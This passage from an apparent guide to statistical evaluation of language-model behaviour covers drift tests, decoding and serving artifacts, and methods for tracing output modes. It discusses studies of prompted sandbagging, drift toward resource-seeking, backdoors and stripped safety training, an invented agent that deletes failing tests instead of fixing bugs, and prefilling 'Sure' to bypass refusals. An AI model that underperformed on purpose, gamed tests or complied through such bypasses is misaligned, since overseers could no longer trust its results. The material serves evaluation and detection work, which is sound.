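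The evaluator can avoid most of these extra runs by comparing the share of runs that the classifier flags in each version. If the classifier recognised the harmful mode perfectly, the comparison would again need about 585 held-out runs per version. But the classifier would first have to learn the mode from training runs that contain few examples of it. General tests are therefore most useful for finding changes that the evaluator did not think to count.

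### Why exact equality is the wrong null

Two versions of a model are almost never identical, so a large enough sample will show a statistically significant difference between nearly any pair. A rise in harmful answers from 2.0% to 2.1% may not matter to the evaluator, but a test on about 315,000 runs of each version would have an 80% chance of detecting it. A service with 100,000 conversations a day produces that many in just over three days.

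It is better to test whether a difference exceeds some tolerance. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) sets the tolerance by rewording a prompt without changing its meaning and including the resulting differences in the null hypothesis. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) reports the size of a shift alongside its p-value, so readers can judge whether the shift matters.

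A non-significant result doesn't show that behaviour has stayed the same either. If harmful answers rise from 20 in 1,000 to 25 in 1,000, the increase is 0.5 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.6. The evaluator can rule out a change of more than two points, but not a change of more than one. Comparing the interval with a tolerance in this way is an equivalence test, in which the null hypothesis is that the change is larger than the tolerance.

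*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) used such tests when it repeated a fairness audit of GPT-4.1 after about a year. The tests ruled out a change of 0.20 standard deviations for five of nine comparisons between groups, but couldn't rule out a change of 0.10 for any of the nine.

The result also applies only to the settings tested. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that were subtly harmful. Kaplan tested whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task needed, using 30 questions, each worded six ways. A separate language model labelled the replies.

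Kaplan first compared two samples from each of 40 model configurations, where the true difference is zero. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40, about as many as we would expect by chance. The fine-tuned models then showed very different changes depending on whether they reasoned before answering:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
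| Change in aligned answers, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in aligned answers, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The baseline is a model fine-tuned only on correct answers. An evaluator who tested the 75% model only with reasoning on would have reported almost no change. Kaplan created this drift deliberately in a small model, so the figures don't show how often ordinary updates cause it. Even so, evaluators should compare versions under every reasoning setting that users can choose.

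### Tests that allow repeated checking

Anyone monitoring a deployed model will want to check the results as they arrive. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, ten evenly spaced checks of the accumulating data raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. Sequential tests keep that chance at 5% no matter how often the evaluator checks.

One kind of sequential test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and runs the old and new versions on each prompt. If only the new version gives a harmful answer, the evaluator multiplies the wealth by 1.44. If only the old version does, the multiplier is 0.56. Otherwise the wealth stays the same. When both versions are equally likely to give a harmful answer, these two outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is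 then at most 1/20, so raising an alarm at 20 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

If the true harm rates are 2% and 5%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 450 pairs on average. That figure depends on choosing good multipliers, which is hard without knowing the rates.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, let a small neural network learn the bets from earlier runs. For each prompt, they multiply the wealth by

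S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where b and b′ are the behaviour scores of the old and new versions, φ is the network's current function, and ε is the tolerance. The example above has ε = 0, with φ equal to 0.22 for safe answers and −0.22 for harmful ones.

The distance between two versions is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If that distance is at most ε, the average of S is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never above 1. The false-alarm guarantee therefore covers every change within the tolerance ε.

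Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero and tested for changes in toxicity. They removed the safety training from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning, saving ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when they compared each original model with itself.

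The tolerance was chosen by measuring the effects of changes considered acceptable. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings gave a distance of 0.0038 in toxicity, and adding examples to its prompts gave a distance of 0.0072 in translation quality. With a tolerance of 0.0072, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translation model in nearly every trial after 100 samples.

A tolerance can hide rare harms. With a yes/no score, the distance is at most the difference in rates, so ε = 0.01 lets a harmful mode grow from 0 to 1% of outputs without an alarm. Severe behaviours need their own scores and much smaller tolerances. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase triggers.

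Betting tests also react slowly if the model changes long after monitoring begins. In the earlier example, 1,000 pairs without a change would typically reduce the wealth to about 0.015, and the test would then need more than 1,000 further pairs to detect the rise to 5%. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats monitoring as change-point detection, which assumes a change may begin at any time and balances false alarms against delay. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) develops another betting test with a tolerance. It raises an alarm only when the mean appears to have shifted by more than a preset limit.

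### Weight change, shift or new mode

A significant test result may reflect a change in mode weights, a shift within a mode, or a new mode. The table shows three possible updates to a model, each of which raises its average harm score from 11.4 to 13.5.

| Component | Old version | Weight change | Shift within modes | New mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 98%, mean 10 | 95%, mean 10 | 98%, mean 12.1 | 92%, mean 10 |
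| Harmful answers | 2%, mean 80 | 5%, mean 80 | 2%, mean 82.1 | 2%, mean 80 |
| Partly harmful answers | none | none | none | 6%, mean 45 |

To tell these apart, the evaluator can fit one mixture to both versions:

p_v(x) = Σₖ π_vk f(x | μₖ + δ_vk, σ)

Here v is the version, π_vk is the weight of component k in that version, and δ_vk is how far the component has moved from its shared position μₖ. EM fits the model much as before, using each version's weights to calculate responsibilities and the runs from both versions to estimate the shared means. Fitting the versions separately is less reliable, because the two fits may divide the same answers into different components.

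The evaluator then uses BIC to compare a model with no differences between versions against models that each allow one kind of difference. Suppose there are 1,000 runs of each version and every component has a standard deviation of 5. Letting the weights differ lowers BIC by about 6 for the first update, while letting all the means move together lowers it by about 79 for the second. The small shift in the means is much easier to detect than the rise in seriously harmful answers, although it may be less important. The shift could also come from a change in the judge, so the same judge should score both versions in a mixed order.

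For the third update, BIC strongly favours a third component. The old version produced no answers of this kind in 1,000 runs, but by the rule of three the component's weight in that version could still have been as high as 0.3%. The evaluator can report that the mode is new to the data, but can't show that the old version never produces it.

*Shared kernel Bayesian screening* (2013) keeps the components fixed across two groups and tests only whether their weights differ. This can mislead if the components have moved, because the estimated weights may change to fit the movement. *Mixture modeling on related samples by ψ-stick breaking and kernel perturbation* (Soriano and Ma, 2017) allows weights and positions to vary separately. Soriano and Ma tested their method on blood from one patient, split into three samples of 5,000 cells that went through separate laboratory procedures. They correctly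 found no evidence that the proportions of cell types differed, and attributed the small remaining differences to shifts in position. An evaluator can run the same kind of control by collecting two samples from one version of an AI model on different days.

### Answer positions under instructed underperformance

Comparing whole distributions may also help to detect deliberate underperformance, because a model doing this may have the same accuracy on a test as a weaker model answering as well as it can. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, looked for a difference in which answer letters the models chose.

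Cacioli gave three small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Each model answered every question under instructions to answer honestly and under instructions to underperform, with the options once in their original order and once rotated, for 24,000 answers in total. An earlier pilot, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), had found that Llama-3-8B chose option E more often when told to underperform, but because the order was fixed, the content of the options could have caused the shift.

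Only Llama-3-8B clearly followed the instruction. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, and it chose E for 51.2% of questions, F for 17.2% and G for 12.1%. The entropy of its answer letters fell from 0.972 to 0.681, on a scale where 1 means all ten letters are equally common.

Rotating the options barely changed this pattern. The total variation distance (the share of answers that would have to change letter for two distributions to match) was 2.5% between the two orders and 48.1% between honest and underperforming answers. In the rotated version, the underperforming model was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% of the time when it was at A.

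The main pre-registered test was nevertheless inconclusive. Cacioli expected the model to choose the same letter before and after rotation for more than half of the questions, but it did so for 37.3%. Picking letters at random with the observed frequencies would have produced a match for about 31%. The preference for E, F and G was therefore stable across the whole set, but it is little help in predicting which letter the model would choose for a particular question.

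Cacioli took one answer per question at temperature 0, so the results don't show separate modes on any single question. The evidence comes from one small model that followed an explicit instruction. Cacioli notes that a more capable model might choose wrong answers by their content and leave no pattern in the answer letters. Cacioli also notes that the false-alarm rate is unknown, because other unusual prompts might concentrate answers on a few positions too.

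## Modes created by decoding settings and serving systems

The decoder or the servers can produce a group of runs that passes every test described so far. Decoding and training can also hide a mode that the model has. Most checks for these effects take little work, because the evaluator only has to repeat some runs under different conditions.

### Temperature and top-p

Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 70% of the time and then refuses, and starts with "Sure" 30% of the time and then complies. These are the mode weights at temperature 1. Dividing the scores by T has the effect of raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so at temperature 0.5 the decoder squares both probabilities. The share of refusals becomes

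0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.84

and the share of compliant answers falls to 0.16. At temperature 0, the decoder always picks the more probable token, so compliance vanishes. It also vanishes at temperature 1 if top-p is 0.6, because "Sorry" reaches that total on its own and the decoder discards everything else.

| Setting | Mode with a 30% opening | Mode with a 5% opening |
|---|---|---|
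| Temperature 1.5 | 36% | 12% |
| Temperature 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 23% | 1.5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 16% | 0.3% |
| Temperature 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 30% | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature shrinks rare modes the most. If the dangerous answers in 5% of Model B's runs all depended on one opening token, an evaluator sampling at temperature 0.5 would need about 18 times as many runs to find one. With top-p at 0.9, the evaluator would never find one.

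Temperature has a larger effect when a model has many chances to enter a mode. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of doing something reckless at each of 100 steps, and a single token determines whether it does. At temperature 1, 63% of runs contain at least one reckless action. At temperature 0.5, the chance per step falls to about 0.01%, and only 1% of runs contain one.

Temperature does not simply make likely answers likelier, because the decoder rescales the probabilities of each token and not those of whole answers. Suppose "Sorry" leads to ten equally likely refusals, each with an overall probability of 0.07, while "Sure" always leads to the same compliant answer, with a probability of 0.3. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers would give refusals a share of

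10 × 0.07² / (10 × 0.07² + 0.3²) = 0.35

The decoder gives the refusals a probability of 0.84, as before, because it draws the first token using the total probability of "Sorry", regardless of how that total later divides among ten answers. At temperature 0, the decoder always produces a refusal, whereas scaling the probabilities of whole answers would always produce the compliant answer, which is the most probable single text.

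An evaluator can't convert mode weights from one temperature to another unless a single known token decides the mode. A mode's weight depends on both the model and its settings, so evaluators should report the settings with the weight, for example as 16% at temperature 0.5 with no top-p limit. Runs at the deployed settings are right for estimating the risk to users, while runs at temperature 1 without top-p give a better picture of which modes the model has.

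### Modes that post-training makes rare

Training can narrow the range of a model's answers before decoding begins. A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers then train it further on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better, and this post-training usually makes its answers much less varied.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

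B = exp(H / N)

Here H is the entropy of the distribution of whole answers and N is their length in tokens. The experiments used 50 answers per prompt from base and post-trained versions of Llama models, on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing. Post-training typically reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Over five tokens, a drop from 12 to 1.2 is equivalent to going from 12⁵ ≈ 249,000 equally likely openings to about 2.5.

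Post-trained models have fewer alternatives to choose from, so decoding settings should affect them less. Yang and colleagues tested this on science questions by moving from temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.9 to temperature 1 with no top-p limit. The base Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the post-trained version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. But the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, so evaluators can't assume that post-training makes the settings unimportant.

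A low branching factor isn't evidence that rare modes are absent. Yang and colleagues measured it with top-p set to 0.9. If one opening has a probability of 95% and another has 5%, this setting removes the second before the branching factor is calculated.

Users had noticed the same narrowing in 2022 and called it mode collapse. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 often gave nearly identical answers where its base model, davinci, gave varied ones. When users asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, for example, it strongly favoured 97. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned this model on highly rated samples, not with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. RLHF had been the first explanation for the collapse. The same post reports less collapse in models that did have RLHF,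 some of which gave more varied outputs than base models.

In later evidence, the training stage that most reduced the branching factor differed between two OLMo-2 models. Yang and colleagues found that training on example answers reduced it more than preference training did in the 7-billion-parameter model (42.3% against 20.5%), but preference training had the larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter model (25.6% against 14.9%).

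Post-training can hide a minority mode from ordinary sampling without removing it. Suppose it lowers the probability that an answer starts with "Sure" from 30% to 0.1% but doesn't change what the model writes after that word. A hundred runs then have only about a 10% chance of including a compliant answer. But anyone who can insert "Sure" at the start of the answer, or find a prompt that makes this opening likely, will still get compliance nearly every time.

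An experiment by Yang and colleagues makes this more plausible. They had the base Llama-3-70B write answers, and let a small post-trained model supply a single word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor dropped after them. They conclude that the narrow paths already exist in the base model and that post-training mainly steers it towards the openings that lead to them. If so, the paths that post-training steers away from may also remain in the model, although the experiment didn't test that.

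Raising the temperature is a poor way to find a hidden mode. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.1% and 50,000 meaningless tokens share another 0.1% equally. At temperature 1.5, "Sure" rises only to 0.7%, while the meaningless tokens rise to 27% in total, and this can happen again at every later token. Supplying "Sure" as the opening and sampling what follows works better. If 90% of the continuations comply, this opening contributes 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.09% to the mode's weight in ordinary use.

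Surprising input can also make a model's next step less predictable. In a simple agent task, Yang and colleagues found that feedback invalidating part of the agent's plan raised the branching factor compared with feedback that matched the plan. The increase was smaller in heavily post-trained models. Agent evaluations should therefore include runs in which a tool fails or returns something unexpected.

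### Variety within an answer and between runs

Asking a model to list what it might do won't reveal its mode weights. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a target distribution and asked each to list hundreds of numbers drawn from it. In one task, the number 2 had a probability of 0.7, and 1, 3 and 4 had 0.1 each.

The models fell into two types. In D-models (for "deterministic"), such as Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, the most likely number at each step generally had an average probability above 90%. In E-models (for "exploratory"), such as Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, the probabilities at each step were closer to the target. In the task above, these probabilities differed from the target by an average of 0.101 per number for E-models and 0.179 for D-models. The gap between the two types was smaller in the finished lists, which differed from the target by an average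 of 0.082 for E-models and 0.113 for D-models.

A D-model can put nearly all its probability on one number at every step and still produce a varied list, because the most likely number changes as the list grows. Gu and colleagues counted numbers within lists and did not compare separate runs. If someone asked a D-model for one number in each of a thousand runs, the preceding text would be the same every time, and the model might nearly always give the same number. An evaluator therefore needs separate runs to estimate mode weights.

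### Different answers at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the decoder makes no random draw, but hosted models still give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the order in which servers add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions, so the answer can depend on how busy the server is.

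The lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

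An evaluator could easily mistake those eight answers for a mode with a weight of 0.8%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains such splits with a recipe whose next ingredient is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. A tiny rounding difference can swap the two probabilities, which changes the share of "eggs" from 100% to 0% at temperature 0, but only from 50.0% to 49.9% at temperature 1.

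Rounding hardly affects mode weights estimated at temperature 1. But it can completely determine the sizes of groups found at temperature 0, so those sizes may reflect the server's load more than the model's probabilities. Runs sent at the same moment are not independent, because they may share a batch size and agree for that reason. Joshi and colleagues add that different chips and software versions can change the rounding.

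With an open model, the evaluator can repeat the runs on a deterministic server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic server that also works with random sampling. Deterministic servers are slower. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

### Several systems behind one model name

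A service may send requests for one model to several different systems. The service's outputs are then a statistical mixture, with one component for each system, weighted by the share of requests that system receives. This can happen by mistake, or a company might do it deliberately, for example by sending easy questions to a smaller model.

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, described a routing error that began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The share was 0.18% for customers who bought access through Amazon Bedrock and under 0.0004% for those who used Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

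Two other faults overlapped with the routing problem. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a server misconfiguration corrupted some output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on 25–28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A compiler bug disrupted the selection of the most probable tokens in Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the symptoms differed between them. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), gives 4 September as the end of the routing problem, a month after it began.

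The routing was also "sticky": after a request reached a wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message. If an evaluator had sent 1,000 requests in mid-August, in ten equal sessions that each stayed on one server, there would have been a 92% chance that every session missed the wrong servers (0.992¹⁰ ≈ 0.92). If one session had reached them, 100 of the 1,000 requests would have been misrouted, which is 10% instead of 0.8%.

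The software around a model can create modes too. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced new complaints to three product changes: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. People using the models directly through the API were unaffected. Each change reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic's evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first.

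The bug in that list would have been especially misleading. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the bug discarded earlier reasoning on every turn until the session ended, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. An evaluator who fitted a hidden Markov model to those transcripts might well have found a persistent "forgetful" state and attributed it to the model.

If the provider doesn't reveal which system answered, the evaluator can spread the runs over time and check whether the mode clusters. Suppose 1,000 runs, in 20 hourly blocks of 50, include 50 harmful answers. If the rate is constant, each block should contain about 2.5 harmful answers, with a variance of 50 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.375. The evaluator adds up the squared deviations of the block counts xᵢ:

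X² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − 2.5)² / 2.375

If the rate of harmful answers is constant across blocks, X² averages about 19 and exceeds 30.1 about 5% of the time. If two blocks contain 25 harmful answers each and the others contain none, X² is 474. An even spread of harmful answers across blocks doesn't rule out a router that assigns each request at random, so the evaluator should also compare endpoints or, for an open model, run a local copy.

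A mode caused by a faulty server still affects the people who receive its answers, so the evaluator should report it, but as a property of the service on those dates rather than of the model.

| Possible artifact | How it shows | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding settings | The mode's weight changes with temperature or top-p, or the groups match pooled settings | Analyse each setting separately, and repeat the runs at temperature 1 without top-p |
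| Post-training that hides a mode | Ordinary runs are nearly all alike | Supply an unlikely opening and sample what follows |
| Rounding at temperature 0 | Runs are identical up to one token and then split | Repeat on a deterministic server, or sample at temperature 1 |
| Routing or a faulty server | The mode tracks endpoint, time of day or session | Alternate identical requests between endpoints and hours, using a new session for each |
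| Unannounced update | The mode's weight jumps on one date and stays there | Compare version identifiers, and run a two-sample test on the same prompts before and after |
| Product software | The mode appears in an app but not through the API | Send the same prompts through the API with a known system prompt and reasoning effort |
| Judge | The groups change when another judge scores the same runs | Rescore the saved outputs |

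## Tracing a mode to the tokens and internal activity that produce it

A mode that still appears with a new judge, new decoding settings and a different server probably comes from the model itself. The evaluator can then look for the point where runs enter the mode and what changes inside the model when they do.

### Every run starts from the same place

When a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Two runs with the same weights, prompt and serving conditions begin with the same activations, because the randomness comes later, from sampling tokens or, for an agent, from its tools.

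Model B gives dangerous advice in 5% of its runs. Every run starts in the same state, with a 5% chance of producing dangerous advice. If Model B has a dangerous latent state, a run enters it only after a sampled token has made that run differ from the others.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reads a model's activations just before the first reasoning token and at later points to predict whether the model will call a tool. The earliest reading can distinguish prompts that usually lead to a tool call from prompts that usually don't, but it can't explain why the same prompt leads to a tool call in one run and not in another, because the reading is the same in both runs.

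The text also determines the model's activations after the first token, so a run has no hidden variable that its text doesn't fix. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that when a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the stored activations by processing the transcript again, and the result is almost identical. But the text can determine internal activity that no reader would notice from the text alone. In an example the paper cites, Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", and an internal feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the first word of the new line.

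### Criteria for a latent state

Since every state depends on the text, an evaluator needs some standard for when "the run is in a careless state" explains more than "the run contains a careless sentence". Four criteria are reasonable:

| Criterion | How to test it |
|---|---|
| It persists | Fresh continuations still show the mode long after the run entered it |
| It links several behaviours | Those continuations also differ in behaviours that don't cause one another |
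| It is readable before the text reveals it | Activations predict the mode better than a good reader of the same text does |
| Changing it changes behaviour | Editing the activations, with the text unchanged, makes the mode more or less common |

Persistence alone is weak evidence because the text already written can be enough to explain it. For example, a model that has written half an answer in French will usually finish in French. Anyone who can resume a run from supplied text can test for persistence and linked behaviours. The other two tests need access to the model's activations, so for a closed model only the developer can run them.

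### Cutting a run and resampling it

Truncate-and-resample finds where a run entered a mode, and it needs no access to activations. In this invented example, a coding agent deletes a failing test in 5% of runs instead of fixing the bug. In one of those runs, it writes 600 tokens of reasoning and then deletes the test. The evaluator works as follows:

1. Cut the run at several positions.
2. At each cut, keep the text before it and sample 100 new continuations with the original settings.
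3. Label every continuation and calculate the return rate, which is the share that ends in the same mode as the original run.
4. Find the two neighbouring cuts with the largest jump between them, cut halfway between, and repeat until the jump covers only a few tokens.

| Tokens kept | 0 | 100 | 140 | 145 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return rate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 91% | 94% | 99% |

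The outcome is as uncertain as it was at the start until the agent writes the five tokens after position 140, "this test must be outdated". From then on, it nearly always deletes the test, although the deletion is still 455 tokens away. Finding this jump in the deletion rate takes about ten cuts, or 1,000 continuations.

The return rate always reaches 100% by the end of such a run because the finished text belongs to the mode, so a rise alone is not evidence of a latent state. Where the rate rises and how steeply are more informative. If the rate had stayed at 5% until the agent typed the delete command, there would be no sign of an earlier state. If it had climbed steadily over 400 tokens, no single choice would have decided the outcome.

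The return rate also limits how common the decisive phrase can be. At token 140, 5% of continuations end in deletion, so the return rate five tokens later, averaged over everything the agent might write in between, must also be 5%. At most 0.05/0.90 = 5.6% of continuations can then reach a point where the rate is 90%. If 2% of continuations contain a phrase like this one, they account for 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8 percentage points of the 5%, and most deletions must start in some other way. The evaluator should therefore repeat the procedure on at least ten runs from the mode and check whether the jumps fall on similar statements.

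The continuations also provide the grouped observations needed to search for latent states. With 100 continuations from token 140 and 100 from token 145, the evaluator can compare how often the agent asks permission, runs the other tests or honestly reports what it did. If only the deletion rate differs, the phrase may have affected only the decision about deletion.

### The theory of critical windows

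By Bayes' rule, the return rate r after a prefix x satisfies

r/(1 − r) = π/(1 − π) × p₁(x)/p₂(x)

where π is the mode weight, p₁(x) is the probability of writing x among runs that end in the mode, and p₂(x) is the same probability among all other runs. A 5% mode starts at odds of 1 to 19, and a return rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The prefix must therefore be 171 times as likely in runs that end in the mode as in the others. For a mode with a weight of 50%, a ratio of 9 would be enough. A rare mode needs much more distinctive text before a run is committed to it.

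Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, developed a general theory of such jumps, which they call critical windows. They treat the model's outputs as a mixture and ask what happens when someone cuts a run from one mode and resamples it. Their main theorem measures differences by total variation distance, as Cacioli did for answer letters. Let A be the original run's mode and B a larger group of modes that contains A. Suppose the cut meets two conditions:

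- prefixes from A and prefixes from B differ by at most ε;
- prefixes from B and prefixes from all other modes differ by at least 1 − ε².

The resampled runs then follow the distribution of B to within

ε (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the total weight of the modes outside B divided by the weight of B.

For instance, the agent might cheat by deleting the test or by hard-coding the expected answer. If the cut comes after the agent has settled on cheating but before it has settled on a method, the resampled runs contain both kinds of cheating in their usual proportions and almost no honest fixes. A run can pass through several windows, each narrowing the range of outcomes. Li and colleagues confirmed this by having Llama-3.1-8B fill in five blanks, each with two options. The chance of reproducing the original answers jumped exactly where the model had written each choice.

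The guarantee is weak for rare modes. If B is a single 5% mode, W is 19 and the error can be as large as 14.4ε. Guaranteeing an error below 10 percentage points requires ε to be below about 0.007, which means that prefixes from the mode hardly overlap with those from all other runs.

Windows can also be wide. Li and colleagues model problem-solving as a series of steps, each of which goes the right way with probability 0.5 + Δ in a strong mode and 0.5 − Δ in a weak one. The window's width is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the difference between the modes makes the window four times as wide. An evaluator who looks only for sudden jumps would miss a mode that a run enters gradually.

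Li and colleagues then looked for windows in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven reasoning benchmarks. They used 400 questions from each benchmark and resampled 100 times at every cut. They counted a window wherever the chance of getting the original answer rose by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. On competition mathematics, windows appeared in 42.2% of runs for Llama, 30.2% for Phi-3 and 16.6% for Qwen-2.5. Llama's accuracy was 41 points lower in runs with a window than in runs without one.

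Part of that gap results from how the runs are selected. The chance can rise by more than 50 points only from below 50%, which excludes runs that give the model's usual answer and favour it throughout. The remaining runs have a larger share of unusual answers, which are more often wrong.

The theorem makes no assumption about the model's internal workings, so a critical window can't establish that the model has a latent state. Even the split between answers with an odd and an even number of words has a window, at the very end of the answer. A window shows when the outcome was settled. To establish a latent state, the evaluator still has to show that the outcome involves more than the words that settled it.

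### Forking tokens

A run that ends in the mode shows only the path the model took. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, also examined the paths it could have taken. They started from one answer, the base path. At every position t, they tried each alternative token w with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 completions after it. Another language model extracted the final answers. The outcome distribution at t is

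o(t) = Σ_w p(w | text before t) × o(t, w)

where o(t, w) is the distribution of final answers after token w. A forking token is one where a likely alternative changes this distribution sharply. To find sudden changes, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far o(t) had moved from its starting point and fitted a change-point model, which divides a series into segments with different levels or slopes.

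They applied the method to GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, on about 30 items from each of seven tasks. The share of items with at least one change point ranged from 0% for tracking coin flips to 63% for joining the last letters of four names. It was between 27% and 43% on the mathematics and knowledge tasks, and 7% for short stories. In one case, the model had to identify an actress by her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia" at token 34. From then on, it almost always answered Mia Sara. Other forks were harder to explain, such as an opening parenthesis before a detail that the answer didn't need.

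Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often an answer would finish without drawing an alternative token that greatly changed the outcome. The average ranged from 13% to 33% across tasks. Sampling noise probably lowered these figures, because a false alarm at any token reduces the estimate for the whole answer. Newer models that check their own reasoning may also recover from a bad token more often, so these GPT-3.5 results are a poor guide to them.

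The method used about a million tokens for each base path. An evaluator can avoid generating most of those tokens by finding the critical window first and trying alternatives only inside it. The evaluator should also weight completions equally, because random sampling already draws probable texts more often. Bigelow and colleagues weighted each completion by its probability, which counts that probability twice.

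They suggest that a model may settle on an outcome as it writes, without planning it beforehand. Resampling can't test this because it shows that a token changed the outcome, but not what changed inside the model.

### Reading and steering the outcome

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied the activations of a small model, Llama-3.2 3B, while it answered algebra questions. They estimated the outcome distribution at each token with the forking-paths method. They then trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, to predict that distribution from the activations at the same token.

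The main comparison was with a probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, which read the same text. If the text alone carried the information, Gemma's activations should have been about as useful as Llama's. On tokens left out of training, the average error was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's, where 0 is a perfect prediction. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. Most of the information was therefore available to another model that read the text, but Llama's own activations gave better predictions.

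That extra part is suggestive at best. The experiment covered only ten questions, and the held-out tokens came from the same answers as the training tokens. Neighbouring tokens have almost the same outcome distribution, so a probe can do well by recognising which part of which answer a token comes from. Llama is also the larger of the two models and might be better at extracting information from the text.

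Zur and colleagues also tried to change the outcome, using a method known as steering. They averaged the activations over 500 runs that ended in a chosen answer, subtracted the average over 500 runs that ended in another answer, and added the difference to the activations of a run in progress. In their main example, the question was whether a bookseller had made a profit or a loss. Steering towards the correct answer, a 3% profit, worked fairly often until the model wrote "loss" at token 114, and almost never after that.

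Across token positions, steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the probability of the correct answer, with both on logarithmic scales. This figure comes from one answer in one example, and much of the correlation could come from a sharp drop in both quantities at token 114. The drop suggests that once "loss" was in the text, the text had determined the answer and the edited activations couldn't change it, although a better-chosen edit might have.

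### Why a readable signal is not enough

A probe can find a strong signal that has nothing to do with a latent state. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses activations from the first step of a model's reasoning to predict whether the final answer will be wrong. The probe's AUROC was 0.787, meaning it had a 78.7% chance of giving a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would score 0.5, and a classifier based on the words of the same step scored 0.59. The paper's subtitle describes the signal as diagnostic, not causal. By the criteria above, the signal would be readable early but would fail the test of changing behaviour.

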